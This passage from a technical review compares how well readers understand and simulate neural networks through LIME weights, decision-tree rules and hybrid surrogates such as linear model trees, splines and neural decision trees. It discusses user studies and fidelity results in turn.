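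Showing only ten weights put the linear surrogate at a disadvantage. The breast cancer data have 30 features and Adult has 105, so readers saw only part of the linear surrogate and could not work out its prediction, whereas they saw the whole tree. The liver data have only ten features, so the list could hold all or nearly all of the weights, and this is the only data set on which people did better with the linear surrogate. One data set is too few to establish the cause, but the test does not separate the effect of an explanation's form from the effect of its completeness.

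Ranjbar and Safabakhsh do not report how many evaluators took part, so the margin of error is unknown. It is also unclear whether a correct guess had to match the network's label or the true one. The two often differ on the liver data, where the network was right only 71% of the time. The trees shown to evaluators were probably smaller than those in the fidelity test, so the fidelity of the smaller trees is unknown.

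Sokol and Flach's pilot study in *LIMETREE* had eight participants, of whom six had a background in machine learning and three knew something about explanation methods. They saw an image divided into three segments with one object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. For each object, Sokol and Flach explained the two most relevant classes, such as golden retriever and Labrador for the dog. This took six lists of LIME weights but one tree. Every participant used both methods, in random order and without knowing the methods' names.

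A typical question was how the presence of the cat affects the network's confidence that there is a dog. Participants could answer that it raises the confidence, lowers it or has no effect. With three objects, there were six such questions per method. Participants answered 25% more of the questions correctly with the tree. If this means a quarter of all the questions, the difference is 12 answers out of 48.

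All eight nevertheless rated LIME as easy or very easy to use, and the tree as difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach suspect that the participants misread LIME's weights and were overconfident. They consider the tree's result promising because a program could extract the answers from the tree.

People did worse with LIME here, which is surprising because the questions seem to suit it. To find the cat's effect on "golden retriever", a reader only has to check the sign of the cat's weight in the list for that label, and the six lists contain 18 weights in total. A full tree over three segments has eight leaves with six probabilities each, and the reader has to compare leaves with and without the cat. One possible reason is that the objects interact. If the cat lowers the network's confidence in the dog only when the ball is covered, LIME's weight averages over both cases, and a participant's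 score depends on which case counts as correct.

### Ratings and answers disagree

People mostly gave more correct answers with trees in both tests, but they rated the trees as clearer in the tree-ALIME test and as harder to use in the LIMEtree pilot. The tasks probably explain much of this difference in ratings. Evaluators in the tree-ALIME test could follow one path from the top of the tree to a leaf and read off a label, while participants in the LIMEtree pilot had to compare several paths, each ending in a list of probabilities.

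Familiarity with machine learning is a less likely explanation, because most of the people in both tests had it. But it does limit what we can conclude, because people who know machine learning have usually seen decision trees before, and a lay reader might need longer to learn how to follow one.

Larger studies also found that ratings are a poor guide to understanding. In experiments with 280 people, Delaunay found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood a network and how well they scored. Hase and Bansal similarly found in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. Ratings may still matter in practice, because a person who finds a tree difficult may not use it outside an experiment, even if it would have led to better answers.

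Fidelity scores cannot replace tests with readers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with attribution methods for images, which mark the parts of a picture that matter to a classifier. None of the faithfulness scores predicted whether a method would help people in practice. Scores for how complex the explanations looked were better at predicting where the methods would fail. These methods were not tree surrogates, but the result gives reason not to assume that the surrogate with the higher R² will be more useful.

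### Weights, rules and counterfactuals for the same network

Delaunay's experiments compared three kinds of explanation for the predictions of two neural networks. One network sorted people into four weight categories, from underweight to obese, using 15 features. The other sorted criminal defendants into four levels of risk of reoffending, using eight. Delaunay recruited participants online. One group received LIME weights, another a counterfactual, and a third a rule from Anchors, a method that searches for an if-then rule under which the prediction very probably stays the same. Half of each group saw the explanation as a chart and half as text. A control group saw only the prediction. Each combination had 20 participants per data set.

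Every participant judged four cases. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the network's prediction and the explanation, ticked the features they thought the network had used, and could then revise their prediction. Delaunay measured precision, the share of the ticked features that the explanation named, and recall, the share of the named features that the participant ticked.

On the obesity data, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, somewhat above 0.5 with LIME, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than the control group's. The kind of explanation significantly affected precision for both networks, but affected recall significantly only for the obesity network.

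The scores measure whether people notice what an explanation lists. A participant could get full marks by copying the list, without knowing how the network would react to a change in the input. Many participants did not copy it, however, and Delaunay suggests that they distrusted the explanation, or that they expected the network to be more complicated and so ticked extra features.

The rules' lead over counterfactuals and LIME is too large for list length to explain. In Delaunay's printed example from the obesity data, LIME names five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Ticking features at random would therefore give an average precision of 0.33 for LIME, 0.20 for the rule and 0.13 for the counterfactual. The scoring may still have put LIME at a disadvantage, because Delaunay grouped its smaller weights under "Other features". A participant who ticked one of those features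 would have correctly identified a feature that the linear surrogate used, but would probably have lost precision.

Participants' own ratings differed much less. On the obesity data, those who saw rules rated their understanding slightly higher, with an upper quartile of about 4.7 out of 5, compared with about 4.2 for LIME and counterfactuals and about 4 for the control group. Ratings did not differ significantly on the defendant data, nor did answers to the questionnaires at the end of either survey. When Delaunay asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some members of the control group did not seem to notice that they had not received one.

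The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how much participants' confidence in their own prediction changed after they saw the network's. On the obesity data, however, explanations shown as charts raised confidence more than those shown as text. Participants there were also more willing to adopt the network's prediction when they had a counterfactual or no explanation than when they had weights or a rule, so better understanding did not coincide with more trust.

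An Anchors rule has the same form as a path rule, so Delaunay's results somewhat support showing a reader one path through a tree instead of a list of weights, at least when the aim is to convey which features mattered. But a path rule can contain conditions unnecessary for the prediction, whereas Anchors searches for short rules. The participants also never saw a whole tree.

### Earlier experiments with whole models

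Several earlier experiments asked people to work with a complete model rather than a surrogate for one prediction. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and rules. People did best with the tables, which lay out the same kind of conditions in a grid. Larger representations led to less accurate answers and lower confidence.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to calculate the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two to five features, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants first calculated a model's output for one input, then for a slightly different input, with any earlier calculations still in view.

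Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram and the logistic regression as a worksheet, on which they multiplied each value by its weight, added the results and put the total into a formula. For the neural network, they had to fill in a similar worksheet for every unit.

Slack and colleagues found that trees and logistic regressions were both easier to work with than neural networks. According to *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the trees also did better than the logistic regressions. Participants became slower and less accurate as the calculation required more operations. In Slack and colleagues' example tree, a path with five questions takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. This count depends on the length of the path, not the number of leaves.

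The advantage of trees over weights in this experiment probably does not transfer to LIME. Much of the readers' work with the logistic regression was multiplication. LIME usually represents the instance as a row of ones, so each feature's contribution is its weight, which the program can draw as a bar. The reader only has to compare or add a few numbers. A tree over the same features also becomes easier to use, since it only tests whether features are present, but it improves less because it required less arithmetic to begin with.

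The effect of size is less consistent than the results above suggest. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, on sets of if-then rules. People took longer to use more complex rule sets, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. The range of sizes may matter, because a few extra conditions slow people down, while a very long calculation eventually leads them to make mistakes.

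Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied the size of linear models in randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models behaved identically and differed only in whether they used few or many features and whether participants could see their inner workings. Participants predicted a model's output best when it used few features and they could see its inner workings. This supports the usual practice of keeping a linear surrogate short.

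However, being better at predicting the model's output did not lead people to make better decisions. People who could see the model were no better at following it when that was beneficial. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test trees. But one of the main reasons to explain a network's predictions is to find its mistakes, and being able to simulate a model evidently does not guarantee being able to find them.

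### Predicting a network without the explanation in view

If an explanation is visible during a test, people may read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal avoided this by hiding the explanations during the test, as *Sparks of Explainability* describes. Participants had to learn how the model behaved from examples with explanations, then predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal compared several kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors. For LIME, they showed five features with their weights, the intercept, the sum of the weights and the surrogate's predicted output.

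LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, while the evidence for Anchors was weaker. When participants had to predict how an edit to the input would change the output, neither method had a clear advantage. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that the creators of Anchors had earlier found the opposite in some forward simulation tasks, where their rules improved precision and reduced effort.

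One reason for the conflict may be that a rule does not cover every input. A reader can confidently predict the output when a new input satisfies the rule, but otherwise the rule gives no prediction. An experiment that counts only confident answers will therefore favour rules, while one that requires an answer for every input will favour weights, which always give some indication. A tree surrogate has a leaf for every input, so it lacks this weakness of Anchors, and Hase and Bansal's result is weaker evidence against trees than against single rules.

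### Small trees and short lists of weights at equal fidelity

Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran the most closely controlled comparison of decision trees and linear models. They trained small neural networks on two data sets with six features each. One network rated wines as high or low in quality, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. They then fitted trees and linear models (logistic regressions) to each network at two levels of complexity. The simpler versions were a tree of depth 2 and a linear model with three weights, and the more complex ones were a tree of depth 3 and a linear model with six. They chose the test cases so that every tree and linear model gave the same label as the network on 90% of them.

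The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a random mixture of both. Each made 40 predictions, some with the explanation visible and some with it hidden, and learned the network's answer after each one. In 40 further trials, they tried to switch the network's prediction to the other class by changing one feature. The table lists the significant differences between participants who saw only trees and those who saw only weights.

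| Task | Data set | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's label, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the network's label, explanation hidden | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the network's label | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People did better with the decision tree than with the linear model's weights on the mushroom data when they could see the explanation. They did better with the weights on the wine data when they had to remember the explanation. Hiding the tree lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the mushroom data and 11 on the wine data, while hiding the weights made no significant difference on either.

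Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people absorb weights more easily than rules, but if the weights had not helped at all, hiding them would also have made no difference. Every group saw explanations, and all participants could learn from the network's answers. The 72.3% on the wines suggests that the participants had learned something useful, but they could have learned part of it from the answers.

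The abstract of *Rules or Weights?* describes tree rules as harder to recall and apply than weights. The results support the claim about recall better than the one about application. When people could see the explanation, they applied the tree much more successfully than the weights on the mushrooms, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no significant difference on the wines.

A participant who always gave the surrogate's answer would have scored 90%, so even readers of these very small trees made mistakes. If someone reproduces the surrogate's label with probability *p*, regardless of whether it matches the network's, the expected score is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). By this formula, people with a visible tree reproduced its label about 86% of the time on the mushrooms and 81% on the wines. People with visible weights did so about 70% of the time on the mushrooms. Participants may sometimes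 have deliberately chosen a different answer from the surrogate's, since they had seen it give wrong answers.

These participants were also the more capable readers, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, for failing basic questions about the interface and the explanations. Among those who passed, increasing the tree depth from 2 to 3, or the number of weights in the linear model from three to six, had no significant effect.

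In a preliminary study, 24 undergraduates thought aloud while they worked, and their comments showed where some of the mistakes came from. With the weights, some students did the multiplication and addition roughly, while others looked only at the signs and whether each value was high or low. One found the arithmetic too complicated when the total was close to the boundary between the classes. With the tree, students followed a path. Once the tree was hidden, some recalled the wrong feature or compared a value with the threshold from a different question.

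Students with a tree usually tried to change the network's label by moving one feature across a threshold, either at the top of the tree or just above the leaf. In the main experiment, people with trees also made smaller changes than people with weights. A small step across the tree's threshold changes the tree's label but may not reach the network's boundary. The 90% match applies to the original cases, not the edited ones, so the 26.8% partly measures the surrogate's fidelity near the boundary. LORE's counterfactuals, which involved no human readers, had the same problem.

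Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people reason with the two forms. It matched the human results fairly well, and by its estimate about 43% of the attempts with trees repeated an earlier change. Bigger changes succeeded more often in the model, which again suggests that the surrogates' boundaries differed considerably from the networks'.

### What is different about a local surrogate

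The surrogates in *Rules or Weights?* were global, so each participant used the same tree or weights throughout, whereas a local explanation is new for every prediction. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) describe users as choosing between inaccurate global explanations and local ones that vary greatly. They propose a compromise for linear explanations, in which people learn one basic set of weights for ordinary cases and a few adjustments for unusual ones.

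The finding that weights are easier to remember therefore matters little to someone trying to understand a single decision with the explanation on the screen. It matters more to someone who reads many explanations to learn how a network behaves in general. Even then, memory would help only if the weights were similar from one instance to the next.

The results with a visible explanation are more relevant, but forward simulation is a strange test for a local surrogate, because the reader of a local explanation normally knows the network's prediction already but may not know how it would change with the input. Slack and colleagues' questions about slightly altered inputs come closer to testing this, as do the trials in which people tried to change the network's label. In those trials, weights did better than trees on one data set and about equally well on the other.

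An experiment with text also suggests that results for global surrogates may not transfer to local explanations. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier would become less confident in its label. When the classifier was BERT, a neural language model, common local explanations did not help people do this, but weights from a linear model that imitated BERT globally did. Participants saw the explanations only during training, so general lessons about the classifier were again more useful in the test than the details of one prediction.

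None of these experiments compared a path rule with a linear surrogate that was the same size, fitted to the same neighbourhood of a neural network, and equally faithful there. Human studies are slow and expensive, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes a recent trend of replacing human readers with language models, but warns that these models can bypass the explanations. A language model that predicted every label from the input alone would do equally well with a tree and with a list of weights, so the two would wrongly appear equally readable.

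## Tests of models that combine trees and linear functions

Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original LIME paper that there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation if a black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance being explained. A tree can represent thresholds and interactions but represents sums of many features poorly. A linear model tree combines both kinds of model. It splits the inputs with a few yes/no tests, like any decision tree, but each leaf holds a linear model instead of a constant.

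### One threshold and two slopes

Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and the black box computes

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_2 & \text{if } x_1<0.5\\ 0.5-0.5\,x_2 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Raising *x*₂ raises the output below the threshold and lowers it, half as fast, above the threshold.

| Surrogate | Numbers to read | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, both features | 3 | 0.25 |
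| Tree with one split | 3 | 0.23 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | 0.95 |
| Linear model tree with one split | 5 | 1 |

The linear surrogate gives *x*₂ a weight of +0.25, the average of its two slopes. This weight has the wrong sign for every instance with *x*₁ above 0.5. The linear model tree gives the correct slope for each instance. A linear model would also be exact if it had extra terms for "*x*₁ is at least 0.5" and for the product of that condition with *x*₂, but someone would have to find the threshold first.

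The same structure works for the "not good" example. A single split on "not" gives 0.5 + 0.4 × good where "not" is absent and 0.3 − 0.2 × good where it is present. Both linear functions are exact, and "good" has the correct negative weight for this sentence.

To build a linear model tree, a program tries many possible splits, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest remaining error. This avoids two of the worst cases for CART. A single linear model fits the sum of ten features without any splits. In exclusive-or, splitting on either relevant feature leaves a linear function on each side, so the greedy search succeeds at the first split even when there are many irrelevant features. The search fails if the output depends on whether an odd number of three relevant features are present, because the first split then leaves an exclusive-or on each side.

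The extra flexibility requires fitting many more numbers. With ten features, a full linear model tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves with 11 numbers each, or 176 in total, while the corresponding CART tree has 16 leaf values. Each leaf therefore needs enough copies to estimate its weights. A linear model tree can also be as unstable as an ordinary tree, because the weights may change completely if two features are nearly tied for the first split and a different one is chosen.

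### LIME, LORE and linear model trees

*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, a 2020 paper by Lahiri and Edakunni of American Express, introduced a local explanation method for tabular data. The method trains a generative network on the instance's nearest real neighbours, then fits a linear model tree to artificial rows from that network. The explanation consists of the conditions on the instance's path through the tree, which the paper calls the context, and the weights of the linear model in its leaf.

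Lahiri and Edakunni explained random forests of 100 trees on three data sets and compared their method with LIME and LORE. The table gives the share of copies that the surrogate and the forest assigned to the same class, averaged over 50 instances per data set.

| Method | Surrogate | German credit | Criminal defendants | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | linear model | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| LORE | decision tree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
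| Lahiri and Edakunni's method | linear model tree | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The ordinary tree did best on all three data sets, ahead of the mixed surrogate. But each method generated its own 500 copies, so the surrogates were not compared on the same task.

A second experiment is a better test of the surrogates because all of them were fitted to LIME's copies. It used random forests again, with 25 instances per data set. The linear model trees had a maximum depth of 4 for classification, with logistic regressions in the leaves, and 2 for regression. For regression, the table shows R² values converted from the standardised error that Lahiri and Edakunni report.

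| Data set | Score | Linear | Decision tree | Linear model tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | label agreement | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | label agreement | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Banknotes | label agreement | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pima (diabetes) | label agreement | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Forest fires | R² | 0.31 | – | 0.69 |
| Abalone | R² | 0.79 | – | 0.89 |
| Car fuel use | R² | 0.66 | – | 0.84 |

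The linear model tree clearly beat the linear surrogate. LORE's ordinary tree handles only classification, so the two trees could be compared on four data sets, and the linear model tree won on only one. Even that win is uncertain, because Lahiri and Edakunni scored the surrogates on the same copies they used to fit them. In a full tree of depth 4, each leaf has a weight for every feature, estimated from only about 31 of the 500 copies.

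Lahiri and Edakunni also scored each surrogate on the other method's copies. A linear model tree fitted to the generative network's copies agreed with the forest on 98% to 99% of those copies, but on only 62% to 81% of LIME's copies. LIME's linear model, fitted to LIME's copies, agreed with the forest on 72% to 97% of the network's copies. They conclude that the network's copies represent the locality better and contain less noise.

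Another explanation is that the generative network learned from only 20 rows per instance, so its copies probably cover a much smaller region, and linear leaves can be very inaccurate outside the region where they were fitted. The regression results support this. On LIME's copies, the linear model tree's typical error was between 1.2 and 14 times the standard deviation of the forest's outputs. Always predicting the average output would give an error of one standard deviation.

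This also weakens the claim that the path shows where the weights apply. In the paper's loan example, the context is an applicant who opened more than 3.5 accounts in the past 24 months and uses at most 81.4% of the available credit. If credit use rises above 81.4%, a different leaf applies and the most important features change. These conditions have no outer limits, so they also cover applicants very unlike the 20 on whom the copies were based. On the three data sets from the first comparison, between 45% and 64% of rows satisfied a typical context, and the surrogate matched the forest's class for 76% to 80% of them. The match was 80% on Adult, where always predicting the lower income group might do almost as well. Anchors' rules were right for 90% to 99% of the rows they covered, but they covered at most 20% of rows.

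### Surrogates that bend

The spline that Shrestha and colleagues used in place of LIME's linear model also combines features of trees and linear models. It sums hinge functions such as max(0, *x* − *t*), which are zero on one side of a chosen point *t* and rise linearly on the other. Products of hinges in different features represent interactions. The fitting procedure adds hinges one at a time, as CART adds splits, and then prunes those that contribute little. A hinge has the same shape as a ReLU with a single input, so the spline bends without jumping. It could only approximate the jump at *x*₁ = 0.5 in the example above, which a linear model tree reproduces exactly.

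Shrestha and colleagues report that the spline's error was 32% lower on average than LEMON's, which uses the same sampling but a linear surrogate. The reduction was 65% compared with LIME, but this figure includes the effect of better sampling. The averages cover five data sets, six kernel widths and three kinds of black box. Averaging the results separately for each kind of black box gives a reduction of 47% for random forests but only 23% for neural networks.

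The size of the improvement also depends on the choice of data sets. In a shorter paper, *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) reported a 37% reduction in error relative to LEMON on three of the five data sets. For neural networks, the average reduction is 29% on those three and 14% on the other two. They describe tree-based surrogates as less able to approximate non-linear relationships, but they did not test any. They also call their explanations more stable because the errors vary less between instances. This variation measures how consistent the fidelity is, but a user who repeats an explanation could still get different hinges.

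*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a smaller change to the linear model. Its method, PL-LIME, gives each feature a piecewise linear effect anchored at the instance. If the bend is at the instance, a feature can have one slope for increases and another for decreases. For *x*² around 0, the best straight line has an R² of 0, while two such slopes reach 0.94 at any radius. PL-LIME then multiplies each estimated effect by a non-negative factor, which shrinks weak effects and keeps the explanation short. In the paper's tests on synthetic and real data, PL-LIME had higher fidelity and stability than LIME. But PL-LIME cannot represent interactions, because each effect depends on a single feature, and a second slope does not help with a word that is only present or absent.

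In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin explain models of physical systems. They divide the copies into clusters by position and by how well a linear model fits them, then explain the centre of each cluster. The model they explain is a small neural network that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk. Under the disk's equations, slightly increasing the angle raises the next speed when the angle is near 0 and lowers it by the same amount near half a turn, so no single slope describes both positions. The user chooses the number of clusters and gets a linear explanation for each, but no yes/no questions for deciding which one applies.

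### Neural decision trees

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos start from an ordinary CART surrogate and soften its splits. A hard split gives +1 if a feature *x* is above the threshold *t* and −1 if it is below. A soft split gives

$$\tanh\bigl(\gamma\,(x-t)\bigr)$$

which rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The number γ controls how steep the rise is. A second layer combines the answers along each path into a score for that leaf, and the output is a weighted sum over all the leaves. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, then adjusts the splits and leaf values together to match the black box.

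The table shows the R² of these neural decision trees, and its difference from the R² of the two simpler surrogates, when the black box is a neural network with four hidden layers.

| Data set | Neural tree R² | Difference from linear | Difference from CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.785 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Iris | 0.860 | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| Wine | 0.518 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Digits | 0.577 | +0.33 | +0.14 |
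| Covertype | 0.632 | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| California Housing | 0.960 | +0.66 | +0.07 |
| Diabetes | 0.920 | +0.03 | +0.36 |
| Ames Housing | 0.713 | −0.15 | +0.21 |

The neural tree beat CART on every data set and the linear surrogate on all but one. On California Housing, R² was 0.297 for the linear surrogate, 0.890 for CART and 0.960 for the neural tree, so softening the splits accounts for little of the gain over the linear surrogate. The largest improvements over CART came on Diabetes and Ames Housing, the two data sets where the linear surrogate had done well. This is probably because Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set γ to 1, and tanh is almost a straight line near its centre. Each soft split then acts partly like a linear term in its feature, so the neural tree can follow a slope that a hard tree would approximate with steps.

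The same softness makes the surrogate hard to read as a tree. For example, with one split at 0.5 and leaf values of 0.2 and 0.8, a hard tree predicts 0.8 for an input of 0.6. With γ = 1 and no further training, the neural tree predicts 0.53, because both leaves contribute almost equally. A reader who follows the path to its leaf would therefore get the wrong number. A large γ would bring the prediction back to 0.8, but it would also bring back the steps in the predictions. In an illustration by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, softening a tree's splits without retraining it badly distorted the regions it assigned to each class.

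They write that one can still trace a path and extract rules, but their theoretical result concerns a different explanation, the surrogate's gradient, which resembles a list of linear weights. They prove that this gradient changes continuously with the input, a property that hard trees lack. However, the proof applies to a single fixed surrogate, and LIME fits a new one for each instance. In their experiments, the neural tree produced the most similar explanations for neighbouring rows on only four of the eight data sets.

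Repeated explanations of the same row also varied more than those from the simpler surrogates. On Digits, their average cosine similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.96 or more for the simpler surrogates. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but it helps only a user who runs the method several times and compares the fidelity of the results.

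### One surrogate for many instances

A single tree with linear models in its leaves can also replace fitting a separate model for each instance. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) divides the whole input space into rectangular cells and fits a linear model in each. It spreads sample points evenly over the space and splits a cell where the errors of its linear model drift most strongly along one feature. It stops splitting a cell when the linear model's R² there exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. To explain an instance, it finds the cell containing that instance and reports the cell's weights, without running the black box again. The cell's edges also show how far the explanation is meant to apply.

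The program recovered two artificial functions almost perfectly, but both were linear within rectangular cells. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that the linear regions of a ReLU network have slanted edges instead. On three real data sets, they measured whether the features with the largest weights were also those whose variation within the cell changed the output most. The scores are rank correlations, so 1 is perfect.

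| Data set | Boosted trees, LIME | Boosted trees, GLEAMS | Neural network, LIME | Neural network, GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| House prices | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

GLEAMS beat LIME on all three data sets when the black box consisted of trees, but on only one when it was a neural network. Visani and colleagues attribute the poor results to the larger number of features and expect more sample points to help. A local linear model tree has less space to cover, so these failures are stronger evidence against partitioning the whole input space than against using linear models in the leaves.

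ILLUME, the method in Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, lets the weights change from one instance to the next without any splits. A neural network reads the instance and returns a matrix *W*, which turns the original features into a set of new ones, each a weighted sum. A single global surrogate, either a logistic regression or a decision tree, predicts the black box's output from the new features. With logistic regression, the weight of original feature *j* is

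$$\psi_j=\sum_r \beta_r W_{jr}$$

where β*ᵣ* is the global weight of new feature *r*. With a tree, each question concerns a weighted sum, and the program converts the answers into ranges for the original features.

Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on 18 real data sets, with boosted trees as the black boxes. ILLUME's weights were slightly more similar between neighbouring instances than LIME's (0.95 against 0.92). It scored far higher than LIME on faithfulness (0.64 against 0.14) and about the same as SHAP. But faithfulness here means that instances with similar outputs get similar explanations, so explanations can score well while naming the wrong features. When the surrogate's class differs from the black box's, ILLUME also substitutes the explanation of a nearby instance on which the two agree, so the explanation always has the black box's label even where the surrogate was wrong.

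Artificial classifiers with known correct explanations provide a more direct test. With four relevant features, the cosine similarity between ILLUME's weights and the correct ones was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for LIME. With 16 relevant and 48 irrelevant features, both scored below 0.1. When the artificial classifiers were decision trees, an ordinary global tree gave the most accurate rules, as Piaggesi and colleagues had expected.

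### Readability of the combined models

The evidence that people can read these surrogates is much weaker than the evidence on fidelity. Lahiri and Edakunni call their explanations intuitive but did not test them with readers. Shrestha and colleagues state that a spline is about as interpretable as a linear regression, but report no user study or count of the hinges in a typical explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos likewise assert that neural trees remain readable. The abstract of *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* describes PL-LIME as preserving interpretability but mentions no experiment with people. Visani and colleagues deliberately left out human evaluations, which they consider hard to obtain and sometimes unreliable. None of the three research questions in the ILLUME experiments concerns readers.

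The methods differ in how much the reader has to read. For a linear model tree of depth 2 that shows five weights per leaf, the explanation of one prediction consists of two conditions and one list of weights. To see how the explanation changes in other regions, the reader has to compare four lists. A spline has no separate leaves, but the reader has to work out which hinges are active for the instance and multiply some of them together. ILLUME shows an ordinary list of weights, but a neural network generates them, so the reader cannot see why the next instance has a different list.

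Readers of a linear model tree must follow a path and add up weights, and some readers in the experiments reported in *Rules or Weights?* made mistakes with each task. Such a tree might still be easier to use than a larger tree or a longer list if a single question removes the interaction that made the simpler explanation misleading.
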